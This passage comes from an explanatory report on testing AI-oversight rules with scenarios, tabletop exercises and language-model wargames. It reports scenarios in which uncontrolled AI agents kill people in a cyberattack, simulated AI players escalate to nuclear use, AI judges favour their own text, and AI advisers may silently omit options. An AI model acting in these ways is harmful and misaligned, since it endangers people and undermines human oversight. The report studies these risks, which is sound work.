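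The scenarios make this gap easy to miss because none of the nine yes-or-no questions behind them concerns what happens inside a public body. The Centre for Future Generations considered including rapid uptake of AI, but left it out because it expected uptake to depend mostly on other factors, such as how capable AI becomes and how fiercely developers compete.

### What "robust" means

In this list, a robust policy is one that the raters thought would help in every scenario, though not equally. A sentence with each policy describes how its value varies, for example "critical" in one future and of "moderate value" in another. There is no published score for each scenario, so readers can't tell how close a policy came to being rejected.

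The introduction warns that the same measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, but none of these sentences describes a future in which the policy does harm. The selection may have removed the harmful policies. The team also used the same scenarios to find policies and to test them, and a policy designed with five futures in mind will tend to look good in those five. A stricter test would add a scenario that someone else wrote after the list of policies was finished.

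The ratings are also rough, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges. The summary and the conclusion each name six very urgent policies, but only four are on both lists. The summary also lists hiring experts and doing research to protect models against misuse, while the conclusion lists simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over chips.

"Robust" can be defined more exactly in different ways, and these definitions can lead to different choices. Suppose the invented benefits agency compares three ways of using AI, scoring each from 0 to 10 in three scenarios.

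| Choice | AI improves slowly | AI improves fast | The vendor withdraws | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract with one vendor | 9 | 10 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Work split between two vendors | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Most claims decided without AI | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

The long contract has the best average, and deciding most claims without AI has the best worst case. An agency could also measure how far each choice falls short of the best one in each scenario, then pick the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. That would be using two vendors, which is never more than 2 points behind, while each of the others is 4 points behind in some scenario. All three choices do at least a little good in every scenario, so a rater who used words instead of scores could call any of them robust.

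The average in the table treats the scenarios as equally likely. If the first two stay equally likely, the long contract has a better average than deciding most claims without AI as long as the chance that the vendor withdraws is below about 47%. Which option has the best average therefore depends on a forecast. A government that compares only worst cases doesn't need probabilities, but a single far-fetched scenario could then determine its policy.

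Events can also change how much weight a scenario deserves. In "Plateau", AI progress flattens by late 2026, which hasn't happened. The case for a policy that is most useful in that scenario is now weaker than when the scenarios came out, unless progress stalls later.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making, a method that tests a strategy in hundreds of plausible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails. This would give a fuller picture than five stories, but running hundreds of cases usually requires a model that can calculate the outcome of each. Engineers can build such a model for a reservoir or a flood barrier, but building one for an oversight office is much harder because the outcome depends on what tired officials and ambitious managers decide.

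Even a policy that performs well in all five futures may not stay effective long enough to matter. Suppose a government hires AI experts at 90% of industry pay, then raises their salaries by 3% a year while industry raises its own by 10%. After five years the experts earn about 65% of the industry rate, and the best of them have probably left. The policy would still be in force, and the scenarios would still show that governments need experts.

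The twenty policies also depend on one another. The Centre for Future Generations says governments shouldn't pick only the ones they like, because missing parts could undermine the whole. For example, a proposed European research centre for AI would need the computing power that the data-centre zones are meant to attract. But the staff rated each policy separately, so the ratings don't capture these links. A policy that works in five futures only if governments adopt several others is less robust than its rating suggests, particularly when the staff gave some of those others, such as a unified capital market, a low score for political feasibility.

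### Have governments changed AI policies after such tests?

Neither Poudyal nor the Centre for Future Generations reports that a university or government changed an AI policy because of the results. Accounts of official exercises give aims and recommendations. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) presents "more robust" policy development as a purpose of the UK scenarios, not yet a result. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *AI National Security Scenarios* came from work with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and makes recommendations to governments. The Centre for Future Generations has cited its scenarios in a submission to the European Commission as evidence that international AI agreements need strong verification.

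Some policies may have changed without a public record. To show that a test made a difference, a department would have to publish the policy as it stood before the test, the weakness the test found, and the amendment that followed. The Australian universities are well placed to do this because the documents from July 2026 are already on file. Someone could score their 2027 rules against the same fifteen scenarios to see which breakpoints had moved, then ask the universities whether the test was the reason.

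## What do role-played exercises show about slow failure?

Role-played exercises put people in a post and record what they decide, whereas scoring a university's documents can show only whether a rule names somebody to make the decision. But almost all the published exercises on AI open with an emergency, so they show more about how officials respond to a failure than about how they might miss one.

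### How a tabletop exercise runs

RAND's Day After AGI series is a good example of the format. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can match humans at any intellectual task, though definitions vary. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes each exercise as a two-hour session for ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called them together. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

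In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on an unfolding event and answers their questions. The facilitator then discusses with them their aims, the options their staff have prepared, and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert returns with new information, which some organisers call an inject and which usually makes the situation worse. The players decide again, and the facilitator asks how their first decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also work backwards to consider what could have prevented the crisis.

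Note-takers record what the players argued about and which capabilities or plans they wished they had, including some they only implied. Analysts then compare the notes from several groups that played the same scenario. The results therefore depend partly on what the analysts think a discussion implied.

Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Participants played for more than 1,400 hours combined, which at two hours per run is about 13 players in each.

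### Crises in Washington

In six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then announces that it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players wanted the government to be able to check such claims and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

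RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times. It begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker, because the best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI would be incompatible. They also recommended stronger infrastructure, a response plan written in advance, and a way to shut down only the most dangerous machines.

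*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

Players in "Two Moonshots" and "Robot Insurgency" found that the government couldn't assess AI systems by itself, a problem that also matters for slow failure. In "Robot Insurgency", they noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies, and that the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it how the AI was behaving. A government in that position depends on companies before any crisis starts. These observations are informed opinion, not a measurement of what the government can do, and 33 of the 50 participants in "Robot Insurgency" were analysts rather than current or former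 officials.

Smith and colleagues write that every scenario in the series represents "an acute crisis for U.S. national or economic security". They chose crises deliberately because, in their view, the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that American policy will probably develop in response to incidents, not ahead of them. If so, it makes sense to rehearse incidents in two-hour exercises like these.

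But like FEMA's basic tabletop, this design can't test whether anyone would notice a slow failure, because players know from the start that something is wrong. The scenarios take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the briefing doesn't mention is the same as today. So a ministry that has lost its experienced staff over six years appears only if the designers write it in. The researchers also supply the options that the imaginary staff present. In a real office that had relied on AI for years, an AI system might have drafted those options, and ministers would find it hard to notice if it had left one out.

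Working backwards from the crisis doesn't fully solve this. Players who have just heard that rogue agents are taking over factories will look for what caused the takeover, and probably won't ask which inspectors had stopped doing inspections.

At least one AI company has rehearsed a similar emergency. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on OpenAI's preparations for a political backlash.

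### A national champion in trouble

RAND Europe's exercises also open with a crisis, but they come closer to slow failure because of what the government had done before it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

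In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were open, so anyone could download and run it. The government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough to control the danger.

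The officials found it hard to act against the developer because they would have had to admit that their own governance had failed and damage a company that the country treated as a strategic asset. A yearly rehearsal like the benefits agency's can keep it from getting technically harder to leave a vendor, but it wouldn't make changing course politically easier for a minister who had praised the company in public. The political difficulty probably grows with every grant to the company and every speech praising it, even if the technical difficulty stays the same.

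The officials also had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so they relied on possibly biased risk assessments that the developer chose to provide. Participants wanted independent technical capacity and a set procedure for developers to share information. Shamir and colleagues note that public funding and procurement would give governments leverage to obtain more information. That leverage is strongest before the government signs an agreement, so the government would lose most of it under a proposal that leaves access to test results until later.

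Participants had no agreed threshold for when cyberattacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They were senior people at a crisis exercise, yet they had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Officials who received the same facts a few lines at a time, in quarterly reports over three years, would presumably find it harder. The participants recommended agreeing on thresholds in advance.

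The designers wrote the state's support for FlowGPT into the scenario. The sessions therefore can't show how likely a government is to get into this position, or when it could have avoided it. An organiser could explore that by having the same players go through the earlier years first. They might approve the first grant, cut the budget of an evaluation team, and sign a contract that leaves the test results with the developer. They would then have their own decisions to defend when the crisis arrived.

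### Eight years in an afternoon

The game Intelligence Rising covers years instead of days. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes its early design, in which eight players acted as political leaders and technology executives. One question behind the design was how willing states would be to "pick up the tab" for harm that their corporate champions caused. RAND Europe's officials faced much the same problem seven years later.

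*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) analyses 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. Each turn stands for two years. Teams choose their actions without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some actions secret afterwards. They also divide their research effort among technologies, some of which require others to be developed first. The facilitator then works out the results, often with dice, and describes how the world has changed.

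In the original tabletop version, a team could take only two policy actions a turn, because the designers wanted attention to be scarce. This limit is useful for studying slow failure, because a government that uses both actions on an election and a dispute over Taiwan has none left for an oversight rule that seems to be working.

In most games, companies moved faster than governments could respond. Governments tended to deal with problems that existing AI products had already caused, and some government players were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale. The game also tracks global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and, in one example from the analysis, falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

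That decline is weak evidence about the real world, since the designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The players' choices within those rules are more informative. Some governments took strong action on AI safety in the early turns and then moved on to other goals. Most players didn't seem to realise that their early choices would limit their later ones. American governments often formed partnerships with AI companies in which the company kept the final decision about releasing the most advanced system.

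In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to release that system the option to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. The format may partly explain this, since a team that waits could lose and the players don't have to live with what happens after the game ends.

The analysis draws on the reflections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. Completed record forms were available for only 17 of the 43 games. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This makes the inattention of the government teams more striking, but we can learn little from it about how ordinary ministers would behave.

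The bigger limitation for testing an oversight rule is that nobody plays the people who carry it out. A government team can create a regulator in one turn, but the facilitator has to decide whether its staff still read the files six years later, and the question may never come up.

Tabletop exercises also informed *AI 2027*. The forecast gives their number as about 25, while the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives it as "more than a dozen" and adds that the group has developed and run over 30. The exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. The group starts it in April 2027 because it considers major government intervention unlikely before then. At that point in the scenario, an American company has built an AI system that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. In some runs, governments are "asleep at the wheel" and let power pass to the leading company,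 but players never see the years in which a government could have kept the staff and knowledge it would need to intervene.

### An hour in an ordinary office

The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for businesses and other organisations, is much closer to the level at which oversight rules operate. Each exercise needs only three to five people, including the facilitator, and takes an hour: ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for responding to new developments ("injects") and ten for agreeing what to do. In the three scenarios, a chatbot misleads customers, a recruitment tool may be treating applicants unfairly, and a grant application written with AI contains false claims and citations.

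The chatbot and recruitment scenarios both cover reliance on a vendor. Facilitators ask who is accountable for the tool's decisions and what controls apply to outside products. If somebody answers "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. These questions are easy to ask and quickly expose a rule that nobody is responsible for. To catch the thin authority that Poudyal found, the facilitator would also have to ask how the owner would decide.

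The grant scenario fits slow failure best. The guide warns that participants may play down the problem because the outcome was positive, which is also how people in a real office gradually stop following a rule. But the facilitator is supposed to increase the pressure steadily and leave the core scenario unchanged, so a slower version would need its own script. In it, the organisation might win six grants in a row and check each application a little less.

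Even the existing exercises could reveal some drift if a team repeated them every year, a few months before the supplier's contract came up for renewal, and compared the answers. For example, everyone might name the same person as a policy's owner in the first year. If that person then leaves and the team gives three different names in the second year, the policy has lost its owner even though its text hasn't changed.

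### How much of slow failure these exercises cover

None of these exercises tests incremental authority transfer, vendor capture and information fragmentation together.

| Exercise | How it opens | Time it covers | Closest approach to slow failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robot Insurgency" | A deadly cyberattack | About a week | Government depends on companies to understand AI |
| RAND Europe | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | Two turns of one crisis | Ministers depend on the developer and have reasons to protect it |
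| Intelligence Rising | Rival states and companies develop AI | Two years a turn | Governments react late and lose interest |
| *AI 2027* exercise | China has stolen an advanced AI system | Usually until superintelligence | Governments let power pass to a company |
| Australian guide | An organisation uses an everyday AI tool | One developing problem | Nobody clearly owns the decision |

Exercises don't have to involve a crisis. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a July 2026 workshop at which participants imagined themselves in a "Slow" and a "Fast" version of 2030, named for the pace of AI progress, then worked back to what people should start doing in 2026. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the 46 participants came from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. They found some common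 ground on using taxation and public procurement to share the wealth from AI, but disagreed about financing and about how likely each scenario was. But they knew from the start how each scenario ended, so nobody had to detect a decline as it happened.

### Formats suited to slow failure

Organisers can spread an exercise over several weeks. *Beyond the hit-and-run tabletop exercise* (Hansen and Pounds, 2009) recommends this for disaster planning because it gives people time to think about their responses, brings in staff who would join the response later, and lets organisers adapt the exercise as it runs. For slow failure, the main advantage is that players have other work to do. An organiser could send the benefits agency's players a packet of papers every Monday for eight weeks, each covering six months of the scenario. A rise in workload that would stand out in an afternoon exercise might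 then get only two minutes of attention between real meetings.

The longer format also allows for staff turnover. If the organiser replaces one of the five original players each week with a newcomer who gets only the written files, by the sixth week nobody playing will remember the opening discussion of the rule's purpose. The remaining sessions then test whether players can learn that purpose from the files.

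Long jumps in time shorten the exercise, but the organiser has to decide what happened during each one. An organiser who wants the rule to fail can easily make that happen. A fairer method is to have players write standing instructions before each jump, such as who may raise the quota and what to do if a reviewer leaves. The organiser then applies the instructions as written, with the same budget and caseload for every group. If review time has collapsed two years later, the players can trace the collapse to instructions they wrote.

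Putting participants in separate rooms can test information fragmentation. The nearest published equivalent is the secret actions in Intelligence Rising, but those teams hide information from rivals, whereas the benefits agency's five bodies are all supposed to protect claimants. If each body had its own room and its 12 errors, two bodies that compared notes would have 24 errors, one short of the 25 needed to reveal the pattern, so at least three would have to compare notes. The organiser records who contacted whom, what they asked for and how long it took.

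If players in different rooms can talk freely, they will probably find the pattern in minutes, because they expect a puzzle. Contact between rooms should therefore be about as hard as it is in real life, for example by requiring a lawyer's approval and a delay of one turn. One player could have a reason to withhold information, as some officials did in Robodebt. A comparison group would see all 60 errors in one room. If that group missed the pattern too, a shared register wouldn't be enough to fix the rule.

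Most of these exercises include roles for ministers, senior officials or executives, but the first people to notice a slow failure may be complainants, union representatives or charity workers. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five RAND exercises to examine how businesses and civil society can make up for gaps in government action. Adding roles for such groups would show whether anyone in government responds to their warnings.

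An organiser could combine all of this in one exercise, with the vendor in a room of its own and its contract up for renewal halfway through, but the exercise would take a lot of time. Fifteen people who each spend an hour a week for eight weeks use 120 hours, so the 1,400 hours that went into RAND's 52 runs would be enough for only 11 runs of this exercise. If the organiser split those 11 between the original rule and an amended one, a couple of unusually talkative groups could make either rule look better than it was.

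## Can language models write and play the scenarios?

Running the eight-week exercise five hundred times would take 60,000 hours of people's time. A language model, an AI system that produces text, could write the scenarios, play the people in them, and judge what follows from their moves. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that AI players allow hundreds of runs in hours, while human players manage dozens in months.

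Scenarios about slow failures need this scale more than crisis scenarios do. If five roles each make one decision a quarter, four years at the benefits agency take 16 turns and 80 decisions. A tester would want to repeat the four years with a shorter contract, slower growth in cases or higher staff turnover, to see which of these affects the result.

### Rewriting stories to compare policies

To compare a huge number of policies, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts with short stories about three harms that AI might do through the media. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined into 2³¹ possible packages, or just over two billion.

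A model rewrote each story as if a package were in force. A model then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. An algorithm recombined the best packages and tried again, looking for the highest value of

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in rated harm, C is the cost according to experts, D is public support, and the user chooses the weights α, β and γ.

Barnett and colleagues checked the model's ratings against those of 109 people who read 18 of the stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. But people in an earlier, larger set had hardly agreed with one another, with an average reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model probably matches the average reader's ratings better than any individual's, so it could miss a flaw that only a former caseworker would spot.

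The plausibility check also caught very little. It removed packages that scored below 3 out of 5, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Yet when Barnett and colleagues left cost out of the formula, 67% of runs included at least one remedy that their expert panel considered legally or technically impossible. One was a law against using AI to misrepresent the facts, though a story about such a law can still read well.

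In its present form, this method can't find slow failures, because each story begins with the policy already in force. It measures how harmful the result seems to a reader, not whether anyone still enforces the policy six years later. A run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days, so a tester could probably afford to have the model rewrite a few promising packages year by year.

### Playing the people affected

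In principle, giving each actor its own model should produce a more realistic dispute than having one model simulate them all. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Policy-Cast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models received a policy and information about earlier events, then predicted whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect, and who would gain or lose.

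On 153 policies, one model that considered all 34 types of stakeholder together predicted gains and losses better than separate models that each played one type. It scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting the separate models read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. In a smaller test, twenty rounds of discussion didn't help either.

The simulated actors also responded strongly to what the script mentioned. Le and colleagues took 121 cases in which an actor had accepted a partner's proposal, and replayed each from the same starting point. The actor took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full argument, and 40.5% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. This is a serious problem for testing slow failures, because a simulated manager who is told that outside reviews are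 available may well order one, whereas in a real office the idea might not occur to anybody.

Some of the partnerships were also wrong. Simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a joint project with the other, but according to the records, the two companies had contributed separately to the same federal programme. In another scenario, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors, but 37 of 72 did once the instructions included a request for a partner from the opposing side.

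The scores for the 34 stakeholder types partly measure whether one model agrees with another, because a model extracted the correct answers from experts' articles. The models playing the actors date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Some of the models tested also had information about events after the decisions they were supposed to predict.

The most useful finding for a tester may be that longer descriptions of the actors' activities and interests lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45, while adding 16 past cases with their outcomes raised it to 0.72. A tester should therefore give a simulated reviewer real past decisions before spending time on a detailed description of the reviewer.

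### What made officials trust a simulation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation developed over 16 months with a university's emergency team. Officials eventually used it. The first version had 100 simulated students spreading rumours online after a lockdown message. The officials thought rumours were an important subject but distrusted the results because they couldn't check them against real conversations.

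Li and colleagues switched to simulating the evacuation of the graduation ceremony, which the officials could watch every year. Mistakes in the early versions were useful. When the officials saw every simulated student walk at the same speed, they asked about people with disabilities, and one official pointed out that students would look for their families. Nobody had mentioned families in the first interviews, though they made up more than half of the real crowd.

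In the final version, about 13,000 simulated people took about as long to leave without an emergency as the real crowd, which took 20 minutes. One official said this gave the team "some baseline trust", and they went on to simulate bomb threats and storms. Opening an extra exit cut the time to evacuate 80% of the crowd in a simulated storm by 23%, while moving the volunteers who direct people made little difference. The team changed its volunteer training and its procedures for different emergencies, and began a formal review of the extra exit.

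That is better evidence of use than most scenario exercises can offer, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer. An accurate simulation of a calm crowd also doesn't show how people would react to a bomb threat. The officials trusted the simulation of the threat because they trusted the simulation of the calm crowd, perhaps more than the evidence justified.

An oversight office's routine figures, such as how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the AI, can be compared with a simulation. The agency could use the simulation to predict next year's figures, then compare them with the real ones at the end of the year. It could not check the predictions for year four in advance, but if those for year one were badly wrong, the agency should put little trust in the later ones. Li and colleagues also found that results were easier to use when the officials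 who saw them could make the resulting changes themselves, but reviewers at the benefits agency couldn't change its budget or its contract.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. They expected the players to escalate. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, had reported that every model in an earlier study escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the simulated crisis games.

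In the first game, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third game, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and it used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation of the escalation is right. The goal is the obvious one, but they ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in two ways: the players had no set goals at first, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Others attribute the escalation to the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and nuclear strategy. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately.

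A test of the approval rule would face the same uncertainty. If the prompt tells a simulated manager to clear the backlog, the manager will probably raise the quota, and the tester may blame the rule for a result that the prompt produced. Simulating the same years again with no stated goal, and then with a goal of fair decisions, would help separate the prompt's effect from the rule's.

### Letting a model judge the moves

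Whoever decides what a move achieves has great influence on a game, as SIGMA's control group did. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the judging procedure matters when the judge is an AI. The test used 378 moves from nine games and kept the die rolls the same each time, so only a different ruling could change whether a move succeeded.

Repeating the judgement changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when models could adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the difficulty freely. A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 outcomes, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes changed by only 8. The amount of disagreement among the four judges on a ruling did not predict whether that ruling was fragile.

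AI is attractive for studying slow failure because it can play extra turns, but each one gives its judgements another chance to vary. Suppose the judge makes one ruling a quarter for four years, and each of the 16 rulings has an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. If each ruling has only a 4% chance of changing, the figure is about 48%.

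A tester can reduce this inconsistency by leaving less to the model that acts as judge. The tester can calculate the caseload, the minutes per case and the cost of changing vendor, and have the model rule only on matters such as whether a finance director would accept a request for staff. Epstein also recommends publishing how the judging worked, how often the judge disagreed with itself, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. One published finding from the games rested on 15 rulings. Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein didn't measure which were right.

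### The demand for a safety case

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument that the game is safe for its intended use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Ordinary benchmarks can't supply that evidence. On this view, the proper use of open-ended wargames for now is to test AI agents that influence decisions.

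Matlin names five ways such games fail. The table gives a plain-language reading of each, with an invented example from a test of the agency's approval rule.

| Failure mode | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A choice somebody has already made comes back looking like a neutral finding | Managers who want fewer reviewers cite 500 simulated years without a scandal |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the judge ruled as it did | The model rules that reviewers noticed an error, but gives no reason |
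| Role collapse | The characters lose their separate interests and knowledge | The vendor volunteers its error logs, as a helpful regulator would |
| Escalation through adjudication | The rulings push events to an extreme that the players' moves did not | A late report becomes a national scandal within one turn |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The model keeps to familiar moves | Nobody thinks of disabling the approve button for five minutes |

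The demand is reasonable when somebody wants to rely on a reassuring result, but excessive for a model that only suggests scenarios, because a person can check each suggestion. If a model generates a scenario in which the vendor's contract has no early exit, the tester can read the contract. Defense One (2025) similarly describes using AI in games as fairly sound when people can cross-check the results and riskier when the subject is unfamiliar.

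Other critics object to AI players in principle. Panda and Reddie, in War on the Rocks (2026), call games played only by AI a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people think. League and Dawson reply that AI will increasingly take part in real decisions, so it belongs in the games. Both arguments apply at the benefits agency, where an AI system is suited to playing the AI that recommends decisions but is a poor substitute for a human reviewer on the 300th case of the day.

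Cohen (2026) adds in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that models bring no grudges to a game and don't forget as people do. A tester can imitate the forgetting that comes with staff turnover by starting a new session after each jump in time and giving the model only the files a successor would have. This removes the memory of earlier turns but not the model's general knowledge, which may include the dangers of rubber-stamping.

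### When AI judges limits on AI

Testing an oversight rule this way means asking an AI system to judge a limit on reliance on AI, and that system might come from the vendor whose power the rule is supposed to check. Epstein used scripted players partly so that no judge would rate its own developer's play, citing research showing that models tend to favour text they recognise as their own. No one has shown that models favour their makers when judging procurement rules, but testers shouldn't have to assume that they don't.

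Shared blind spots are a danger even without favouritism. If the same model recommends decisions, plays the reviewers and judges the results, an error it can't recognise will pass all three stages. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a military version, "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who share models lose the variety of thought that would let them notice what the models miss.

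The test can also decay in the same way as the rule. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each of 500 scenarios needs 83 hours, and will be tempted to read the model's summary instead. After a few years, nobody may remember how to write a scenario without the model. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) advise policymakers to keep the capacity to do the work without a model and to choose the model and its infrastructure deliberately. A vendor's update to the model could also move a breakpoint between annual tests, even if the rule stayed the same. Storing a fixed copy of the model would prevent that, but the copy would gradually fall behind the systems in use.

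Human experts have shared blind spots too. They often have similar training and careers, and some of the same people apparently played in both of the 1964 SIGMA games. League and Dawson therefore want to compare AI with human players, not with perfection. They concede that the two differ in an important way, because changing the people in a game averages out some of their quirks, while every run of one model has the same bias. They compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise answer that is still wrong. Using models from several companies helps only if their biases differ.

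### Separating variety from invention

A model may write 500 scenarios that contain only a handful of ideas. The tester should sort them by the assumption that fails first and count the groups. A standard estimate from I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next scenario adds a new group at roughly the number of groups with only one scenario divided by the total number of scenarios. If two of the nine groups found in 500 scenarios contain only one scenario each, that chance is about 0.4%. The tester can then stop, but has learned only that this model is unlikely to produce new groups.

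Former reviewers, claimants' advisers and someone who has negotiated such contracts should list possible failures before they see the model's output. If they list ten, and the model's list has seven of those plus four others, the three missing failures suggest what kinds its output tends to leave out. The same people can check whether the four additions could happen under the actual law, contract and budget. Any that could are useful, whether or not the model understood them.

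A tester also needs to know whether the model is reasoning about the case or repeating a known story. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. Robodebt is a poor test because a model's training data probably includes how it ended. A better test would use an office's unpublished records and withhold the last two years from the model. The tester would then change one fact that ought to matter, such as giving reviewers twice as much time, and see whether the story changes.

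## When do scenarios mislead, and do they improve decisions?

A scenario writer, human or AI, can reason well about a rule and still give readers a wrong idea of how likely it is to fail. One scenario is enough to prove that a failure is possible, if every step could happen under an agency's actual law, contract and budget. But a team that writes twenty scenarios and finds no failure hasn't shown that the rule is safe, because it may have missed a way the rule could fail.

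How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how good the testers are. The chance that the rule has a serious weakness, after they have looked and found nothing, is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

where p is the chance of a weakness before the test and d is the chance that the testers would find it if it existed. If p is 50% and d is 60%, a clean result lowers the chance of a weakness to about 29%. If d is only 10%, the chance stays at 47%, and the agency has learned almost nothing. Organisers rarely know what d is. They could estimate it by adding a few known flaws to a draft rule and counting how many the testers find, though planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

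### Why a convincing story can be unlikely

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A seventh step with the same odds would lower it to about 21%. A reader who finds every step likely may well find the whole story likely, although it probably won't happen.

Critics can misuse this arithmetic too. The 26% is the chance of one course of events, and the rule could fail in other ways. If each of ten independent problems could defeat a rule and has a 7% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, point out that people who think in scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, and underrate outcomes that can come about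 in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. So the hopeful story that a proposal's supporters have to write for scenario scrutiny may mislead them more than a story of failure would.

A writer can make a scenario more probable by leaving out steps the failure doesn't depend on. If reviewers would run out of time whether or not the vendor raised its prices, the price rise shouldn't lower the scenario's probability. Removing two such steps from the six raises the probability from 26% to 41%.

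### Experiments on detail

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people notice that detail makes a story less likely. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chance of various events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome together with a possible cause.

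| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

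The estimates in the last column should be lower or equal, because any flood that follows an earthquake also counts as a flood. Instead, the forecasters gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability of the break alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

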